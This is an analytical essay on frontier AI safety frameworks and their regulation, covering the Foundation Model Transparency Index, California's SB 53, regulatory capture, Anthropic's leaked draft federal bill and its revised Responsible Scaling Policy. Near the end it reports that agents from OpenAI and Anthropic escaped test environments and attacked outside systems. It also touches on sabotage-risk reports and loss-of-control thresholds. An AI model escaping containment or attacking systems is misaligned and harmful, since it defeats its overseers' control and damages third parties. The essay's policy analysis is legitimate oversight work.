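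Publication allowed the researchers to compare versions of the companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave twice the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of one threshold for AI research. The later version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI changed many uses of "would" to "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company gave a clear justification, so outsiders could see that the promises had become weaker but not why. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published lengthy reasons for giving up its promise to pause unilaterally.

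A broader measure of openness fell during the same period. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, the model itself, and how people use it after release. The average was just under 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

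Part of the fall comes from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, a larger drop than the average.

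Wan and colleagues found that companies were least open about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects the models have. Companies often published the results of safety tests, but with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders could not tell how much of a good score came from memorised answers.

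Signatories to the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code made them more open, because companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign, and the Commission could not yet enforce the duties that the Code supports.

Few ordinary people are likely to read any of these documents. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Low readership is a smaller problem for frameworks than it sounds, because a few expert readers can act for everyone else, as the Midas Project did when it noticed OpenAI's missing risk tiers. But expert readers disagreed about OpenAI's table of risks, so a reasonably competent citizen would probably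 struggle with it.

### Could mandatory disclosure backfire?

Some critics fear that publishing a rule will take the place of having a good one. Legislators can tell voters that they have acted, and companies can point to a document when anyone asks about safety. The SaferAI researchers concluded that frameworks were better suited to helping companies develop their own practices than to letting outsiders hold those companies accountable. A law that relies on frameworks for accountability may therefore fail to provide it.

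*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) did not propose publication as a complete solution, and called for outsiders to check what companies disclosed. This answers the objection to disclosure in general, but not to SB 53, which left out most of that checking.

Evidence from other disclosure laws is also less encouraging than supporters once thought. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 per cent, and their study became standard evidence for disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later found similar falls in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had struck the whole region just before the grades appeared, so admissions were bound to fall afterwards.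 The difficulty of showing that even a simple letter grade works is a reason not to assume that publishing a long technical document will improve a company's conduct.

Liability for false statements could also make companies say less. A lawyer reviewing a framework has good reason to replace "we will" with "we may" and to remove any figure that a prosecutor could check. The changes at xAI and Google DeepMind fit this concern, but both companies made them before SB 53 took effect. Fear of its penalties therefore can't fully explain them, although the companies may have expected regulation.

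The SaferAI researchers accept that detailed promises create legal exposure, but argue that this exposure is what makes a promise worth having. Their argument is convincing only if companies can't avoid the exposure by making vague promises. SB 53 limits this only by specifying the topics that every large developer must address.

Publicity can also discourage candour inside an organisation. The encyclopedia's entry on publicity describes evidence that expert advisers with careers to protect are less likely to dissent when their discussions are public. An engineer might hesitate to call a model dangerous if the remark could later appear in a newspaper. The entry also discusses a compromise from constitution-making, in which committees meet in private and then defend their proposals in public. An AI developer following this approach would publish its framework, its test results and its reasons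 for a release, but keep the preparatory arguments confidential.

The objection to the redactions SB 53 allows is that companies will remove exactly the information people need. But some secrecy is justified. Police planning to raid a criminal gang cannot announce the date, and the encyclopedia uses a similar example to show that a plan can depend on secrecy without being unjust. A developer that published the details of its defences would help thieves.

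A reasonable solution is to publish the rules for what may be kept secret. The encyclopedia defends this approach for government documents, provided that people can debate the grounds for withholding them and someone checks how officials apply those grounds. SB 53 meets the first condition, because the legislature listed the grounds in the statute. It is weaker on the second, because no official routinely compares the full text with the published version.

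Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, since much of the important detail is properly confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They propose that auditors examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, and they define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

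Employees are another check, because they know what the company has left out. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects.

### Have companies let the public help write the rules?

Companies have sometimes gone beyond publishing their rules and asked the public to help decide them. From 2009 Facebook let its users vote on policy changes, but the result was binding only if at least 30 per cent of users took part. In December 2012 it held a vote on whether to end the system. About 670,000 people voted and nearly nine in ten wanted to keep it, but a binding result required some 300 million votes. Facebook treated the result as advisory and abolished the system.

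In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic's own "constitution", the list of principles it used to train Claude, shared about half of its ideas with the public's version. The company trained an experimental model on the public version and found the model equally capable and somewhat less biased. It did not adopt that version for its product, but when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, about respect for disability rights.

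OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of gathering public views on how AI should behave. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people to judge chatbot answers and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. Where the two differed, it changed the document on some points and declined or postponed changes on others. Meta held discussions about chatbots with some 1,500 people in four countries in 2023, but did not promise to follow their advice.

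These exercises had some influence, and the participants considered difficult questions that most users never see. But the companies chose the questions, decided which answers to accept, and did not have to tell participants why they rejected a proposal. In Lazar's terms, the companies consulted people but did not obtain their authorisation.

The AI exercises also dealt with how a chatbot should talk to its users, not with how much catastrophic risk a developer may impose on everyone else. A panel of citizens could consider how much of that risk is acceptable, although developers might say the subject is too technical for the public. Estimating the risk does take expertise, but experts could first explain to the panel what the estimates are and how uncertain they are.

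## Does codification protect the leading developers?

When a law adopts a company's safety practices, that company has less to change than its competitors do. Critics of AI regulation often call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. But a leading developer could gain from either strict or weak rules, so it matters which kind the leaders have asked for.

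### How can a company gain from regulation?

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. Established companies commonly want the state to keep new rivals out. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

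Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a market leader's cost per unit and $3 to its smaller rivals', and the market price rises by $2. The leader earns $1 more on each unit it sells, and comes out ahead unless it loses too many sales. It can do this without selling at a loss or driving anyone out of business.

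Capture can also keep rules weak, which the leading developers would want if strict rules hurt them more than their rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators have to rely on those companies for expertise.

California's SB 53 does not require a new developer to get a licence or official approval for its framework or model, so it does not give the leading developers the formal barrier to entry that Stigler thought established firms would want most. Any advantage for the leaders has to come from compliance costs, the content of the standards or influence over the drafting.

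### Do compliance costs weigh more on small companies?

Writing a framework and testing a model cost a company much the same whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million, so the burden is greater for small companies. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of these costs for SB 53. The nearest figures come from a 2021 study for the European Commission, which covered the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. It estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000. Researchers from the Commission's study objected that many companies already had a quality management system and would pay much less.

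Testing a frontier model probably costs far more than €330,000, so the table below also includes an invented figure of €10 million.

| Annual revenue | €330,000 as a share of revenue | €10 million as a share of revenue | Would SB 53's framework duty apply to a frontier developer of this size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | 3.3% | 100% | No |
| €600 million | 0.06% | 1.7% | Yes |
| €20 billion | 0.002% | 0.05% | Yes |

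SB 53 spares smaller developers most of the burden, which would be heaviest for them, by requiring only developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework. The law counts affiliates' revenue too, so a large company cannot avoid the requirement by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish transparency reports and comply with the whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These duties probably cost little. Anthropic, commenting on the draft of California's expert report, said transparency could be "low-cost, high-impact".

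Compliance costs could still matter among the companies above the threshold. In the example, €10 million is about 33 times as large a share of revenue for the company with €600 million as for the one with €20 billion. But both must already pay to train a frontier model, and the need for computing power keeps out far more competitors than compliance does.

The exemption reduces safety because a start-up with little revenue could train a dangerous model and would not need a framework at all. The EU has no revenue threshold for its systemic risk duties, although its Code of Practice states that smaller companies should be able to comply in simpler ways.

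### What happens to developers that publish their weights?

Developers that release their model weights for anyone to download have a different problem, because safeguards such as monitoring for misuse and closing accounts work only if the developer keeps control of the model. Users can also often train a downloaded model a little further to remove its tendency to refuse requests.

Disclosure duties are no harder for open-weight developers to meet than for other developers, because both can describe their approach to risk. Under SB 53, an open-weight developer could state that it relies on testing before release and comply in full.

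Substantive duties are harder to meet for developers that publish their models' weights. SB 1047 would have held a developer responsible for versions of its model that other people made, unless those people spent at least $10 million modifying it. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. A signatory to the Code may have to restrict or recall a model whose risk becomes unacceptable, and nobody can recall published weights. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to be more confident that its model is safe before release than a competitor that can withdraw access later.

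This favours companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their best models and keep the weights. But the difference in risk between open and closed weights is real, so the advantage isn't evidence of capture. A rule that ignored the difference would favour open-weight developers instead. The Code also spares open-weight developers the expense of guarding weights they have already released.

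### Who decides what counts as best practice?

Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The law added little for those companies beyond the risk of a fine. A competitor without a framework had to write one, train staff to apply it and start publishing reports.

Codification gives the leading developers only a small advantage in California, because SB 53 requires little of a framework and any large company can write an undemanding one. The advantage could grow, because large developers must describe how they incorporate what the bill digest, reproduced by CalMatters, calls "industry-consensus best practices", and SB 53 does not specify whose agreement makes a consensus.

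Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes reports on how to test models and set thresholds, and only companies that develop frontier models can become members. A consensus among its members could come to define good practice for companies that took no part in the discussion, and it could also affect the public, which bears the risk.

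For now, a developer can depart from consensus practices and still comply with SB 53 by explaining why. Illinois's auditors, who start work in 2028, may treat those practices as the normal standard, and so could a court in a negligence case. The EU Code goes further because its definition of best practice depends on what providers accept, which gives the leading developers some control over how strict the Code is.

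Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes instead that a federal agency set standards through a formal process, drawing on what companies have already promised. The agency could then hold every developer to those standards. The leading developers' practices would still inform the standards, but the agency would decide which practices were good enough.

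### Which companies backed the rules?

If the leading developers expected strict rules to hurt their rivals more, they should have welcomed SB 1047. Most of them fought it.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Lobbied against it | Signed |
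| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it | Refused to sign |

Google also opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It was asking for one set of duties instead of several, which would have saved it money without raising anyone else's costs.

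*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under that approach, the state would mostly have punished companies after a catastrophe and would not have judged their precautions beforehand.

Amodei defended this history in a statement on 7 December 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He concluded in 2024 that the governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that all the large companies, which did not yet include Anthropic, detested it. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He then tried and failed to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition.

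Amodei's account of SB 53 offers more evidence of influence. Anthropic wrote a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill. He says lawmakers later had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would stay neutral. If he is right, the largest AI companies had something close to a collective veto over the law that regulates them. Amodei has an interest in blaming others for the law's weakness, but his account fits the lobbying that other reports describe.

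Advocacy groups as well as companies shaped SB 53. The three sponsors named in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, are all advocacy groups. The Midas Project, the group that most often accuses OpenAI of breaking the law, could do so only because those sponsors and Senator Wiener got the bill passed.

### Evidence and staff

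Companies' lobbying positions are public, but much of their influence on policy is not. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies shape policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials work on), thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management. Seven said officials defer to the industry because of its status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

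The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals. What happened in California is closer to those outcomes than to a plot to burden small rivals. The counts come from 17 interviews, so they indicate which channels experts notice but cannot show how often a channel changed a law.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a route to regulatory capture. The study used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical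 material, their comments should have contained more of it.

The word "alone" matters because a company that can call a senator's office may not bother to cite sources in a public comment. The study also measured only what people submitted and not how agencies used it, and earlier research that it reviews found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's preferences without the group having captured anyone.

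*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is much more pessimistic. It identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms, most often attempts to control how people talk about AI and ways of avoiding existing law. One of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation. The paper's categories are broad, and a company that makes this argument in public may be trying to persuade people without capturing a regulator.

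Staff also move between the companies, the regulators and the bodies that write the rules. Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball was the adviser who joined OpenAI. According to the study of SB 53 by Ziosi and co-authors, one of them, Michael Chen, joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. At the federal level, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano had left OpenAI several years before he became the institute's head of AI safety.

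Few people understand both frontier models and regulation, so some movement between developers and regulators is unavoidable, and a regulator that hired nobody with industry experience would be easier to mislead. None of these moves proves favouritism. But an official who hopes to work for a developer one day has a reason not to antagonise it, and California has few officials to enforce its law.

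### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The clearest example of a company drafting legislation is a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says a spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

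Anthropic's draft would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft takes these figures from California's SB 53, a disclosure law that uses them to determine which risks a company must write about, and would make them a limit on federal power.

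According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and prove its case to block a model, and no other agency or official could have suspended one. Independent evaluators would have registered with the Department and periodically examined developers and their models. The developer could have paid them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

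The draft would also have displaced state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. It would not have displaced state laws on child safety and civil rights.

Advocates of AI safety were the angriest critics of Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price, much as rating agencies competed for bond issuers' business.

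Critics made similar complaints about the rules for the court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim also objected that the Department could never set standards for a safe model, so with the state laws gone, only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. He praised the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

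Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals in the form of a bill. He defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and compared it to the urgent court orders available for workplace dangers. He was willing to reconsider the thresholds. He conceded more on pre-emption, promising new wording to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

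Mowshowitz answered that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, but losing control of a frontier model might be permanent. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. He also noted that the evaluator, whom the developer would choose, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

In December Amodei went further than Cimino. In the statement that 凤凰网科技 translated, he said the pre-emption clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill. He had not read the text because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. That view is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement that Congress should act on these policies.

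The company's position had moved twice in six months.

| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's statement, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | The government can block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests | Only a federal court can, at the Commerce Department's request | Government can delay or block a release, preferably through a set procedure such as the courts |
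| State safety laws | Stay in force unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous | Federal law replaces the main ones | Federal law mainly sets a minimum |
| Outside evaluators | Mandatory testing | Registered, without a licence | Embedded in the company, with access similar to an employee's |

The June version, described by Khan and Quartz (2026), went further than OpenAI's proposal of the same month, under which the evaluator could not block a deployment.

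Amodei still defends the use of courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to follow a disciplined procedure and may approve too many, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This is plausible for routine decisions but less so in an emergency, when the delay itself is dangerous. It also does not explain why the draft required the court to consider only the harm from blocking a model.

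The draft is a poor example of raising rivals' costs, because its evaluators would have been cheap and it would have freed every developer from several state laws. It fits the experts' worry about weak regulation much better. The leaders would have gained most because they own the models that a government is most likely to want to stop. A less cynical explanation is that Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. The administration had tried to exclude the company from government work, and Mowshowitz notes that it had already stopped one of the company's models, Fable 5, without a formal procedure. Anyone who worries about a government using safety powers to punish its critics might also want a judge involved.

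### Would weaker rules help the leaders more?

Amodei writes that he read the economics of regulatory capture while working on SB 1047. He accepts that capture occurs in some industries but thinks the charge makes almost no sense for AI regulation. The largest developers mostly opposed the strictest bill, which partly supports his view. Before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. He also expected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers to press a central AI regulator to protect their incomes.

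A company that endorses a law like SB 53 also limits itself, since the state can then fine it for ignoring its own framework. Without such laws, a leading company could copy the least careful company in the market whenever competition required it. It could also use its advantages in money and computing power with fewer delays. So the leaders might well be better off if a legislature rejected every rule that a leading company supports.

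But a company can commit to easy rules to avoid harder ones, and defenders of SB 53 cannot show that Anthropic and OpenAI gave up much. A better test is whether a company supports rules that would force it to change. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Amodei says Anthropic also helped to obtain Illinois's audit requirement and pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in several other states.

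Even this test may not distinguish a sincere company from a calculating one. Anthropic's framework scored highest for governance among the twelve that SaferAI graded, so frequent audits might cost Anthropic less than they would cost its rivals, as Salop and Scheffman's theory would predict. If so, both kinds of company would support the same bill. Amodei's proposal for a waiting period, to slow down the use of AI to build better AI, raises the same difficulty. It would delay Anthropic's own models, which SB 53 does not do, but it would also make it harder for a company that is behind to catch up.

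## Who can revise the rules once they are in law?

Developers can rewrite their safety frameworks, while legislators, regulators and voters can change the laws that rely on them. Developers have been much faster so far. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. California's governor decided in 2026 that SB 53 was too weak, but by December the state had only recommendations for strengthening it.

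### Which company document does the law enforce?

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify material changes to its "frontier AI framework", but not to its other safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two documents, one to satisfy the law and one of their own.

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic separated its legal compliance document from its voluntary policy. The new Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as threats to human existence, and leaves California's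 numerical definition to separate documents.

OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, dates from May 2026. OpenAI says it is the framework that California requires and that it is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law.

This affects what California can enforce. The Preparedness Framework contains both the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release and the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. But since May, the duty to comply has applied most clearly to the other document, which describes assessments of models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, while the model was still in development. If OpenAI had continued, it would have broken the Preparedness Framework, but it is less clear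 that California could have fined the company.

The legal document is broader in one respect, since it includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and describes no tiers for it, but three for each of the other dangers. That weakens the part of the Midas Project's September complaint that concerned missing tiers for manipulation.

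Companies have good reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from the framework the law requires. The law's definitions may not match the dangers a company worries about most, and a company may be more ambitious in a policy that no prosecutor can enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers the voluntary policy. But if a company moves a demanding promise from the framework into that policy, the state can no longer penalise it simply for breaking the promise.

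### What did OpenAI change before the law applied?

OpenAI made its best-known revision in April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, when it had no legal duty to explain the change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as stricter about what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI also promised to publish reports on its safeguards with each new model, according to The Decoder. The revision also removed persuasion and added the clause on rivals, which critics singled out, Fortune reported.

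OpenAI published the new text and gave reasons for the main changes, and SB 53 would have required little more than that. The law matters more for companies such as xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened promises in 2025 without a clear justification.

### What did Anthropic rewrite in 2026?

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not "quietly" abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its own best-known commitment and gave its reasons. It made that change in its voluntary document, which is separate from the compliance framework.

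Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins with the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to reach one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

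Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, from 24 February 2026, begins with the safeguards the company thinks it can maintain alone. Previously, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards that it could lower if its rivals were careless. It now promises to delay developing and deploying its most capable models, if necessary, when it has a clear lead over its rivals or strong evidence that all the relevant rivals have contained the risk.

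If two rivals were about to release very dangerous models with weak safeguards, the 2025 policy would have required Anthropic either to keep its own safeguards or to use the exception and also press the US government to regulate. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because neither of the situations that create that duty would apply.

| Subject | Policy of May 2025 | Policy since February 2026 | Effect |
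|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if safeguards are inadequate, with an exception for careless rivals | Required only in the two situations above | Looser |
| Defence against theft by foreign states | Required at a higher capability level | A recommendation to the whole industry | Looser |
| Safeguards already in place | Subject to the exception | Kept whatever rivals do | Tighter |
| Reporting on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall assessment every three to six months, covering some internal models | Tighter |
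| Nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks | Included, though cyberattacks were only under assessment | Omitted, but covered by the compliance framework | Moved |

The last row runs against the usual worry, because here the enforceable document covers more dangers than the voluntary one.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the results no longer showed that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently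 not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it argued that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Williams and Freund mention that the old structure also gives a company a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, because it would then face a costly pause.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to judge such a change from outside. In the company's 2025 policy, one threshold was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher there. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in its new policy and kept a higher one, a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

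The timing looks bad because a model that crossed the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to argue that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. In Anthropic's defence, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February even though it believed the model was below the threshold.

In July Anthropic settled a doubtful case about the new threshold. If AI research would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools kept it steady, the model would not count as crossing the threshold, even though the tools had doubled the speed of progress relative to what it would have been without them. Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend may well continue without the sudden acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

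Some smaller revisions strengthened oversight and others weakened it. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request independent reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July the company stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance, and promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees.

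The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also disliked it at first, and they still fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. But they concluded that it is better to admit a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper and ignore it.

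That seems right as a judgment about honesty, but people outside the company had no part in the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. The pause suggests that Anthropic was still willing to slow down after dropping its old promise. The company had stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it is also free to decide when the pause ends.

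### How can the public change the rules?

The laws themselves provide several ways to update the rules, and each covers only part of them.

| Route | What it can change | Who decides | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's yearly advice on definitions | Which models and developers the law covers | The legislature | Academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, among others |
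| New York rule-making | The details of developers' duties | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anyone who comments on a proposed rule |
| European Commission delegated act | The computing threshold for systemic risk | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | National experts and, normally, anyone who comments on the draft |
| Review of the EU Code | The named risks and the procedure for managing them | The drafters, with official approval | Model providers and national authorities, with support from civil society and academics |

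By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise on whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the technology. It can, for example, recommend a different computing or revenue threshold. The department is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so it does not have to consider whether 50 deaths is the right figure or whether the law should cover another kind of harm.

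In New York, state agencies normally publish a proposed rule and accept comments for 60 days, so residents can object to the text before it takes effect. An agency cannot override the statute that gives it power. For example, the office that oversees AI developers could clarify what they must report but could not replace the legislature's definition of catastrophic risk with its own.

In the EU, Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold of 10^25 computing operations through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. This procedure can quickly change which companies have to manage systemic risk, but not how much risk they may accept.

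The EU could revise the Code to add a fifth risk that companies must assess, or to set a limit on acceptable risk. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage reviews "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge, but sets no date for the reviews. A company that dislikes a revision can decline to sign it, so the drafters face the same pressure as in 2025.

Californians can also bypass their legislature by collecting signatures to put a law to a popular vote. The California Legislative Analyst's Office has already analysed one proposed initiative on AI. Initiatives give voters the most direct control, but they can make later corrections harder, which is a serious drawback when AI changes so quickly. The legislature cannot amend a law passed by voters without another popular vote unless the initiative allows it.

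### California reconsiders

Several events in 2026 created pressure to revise SB 53. During the summer, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that public alarm grew in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans". Several industry leaders then endorsed Amodei's call to slow development.

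On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. It gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law on four subjects:

- outside safety evaluators at AI companies
- independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires
- a "kill switch" for dangerous models
- reporting of a wider range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model

SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability and yearly audits, so Newsom was asking for advice on measures he had vetoed two years earlier.

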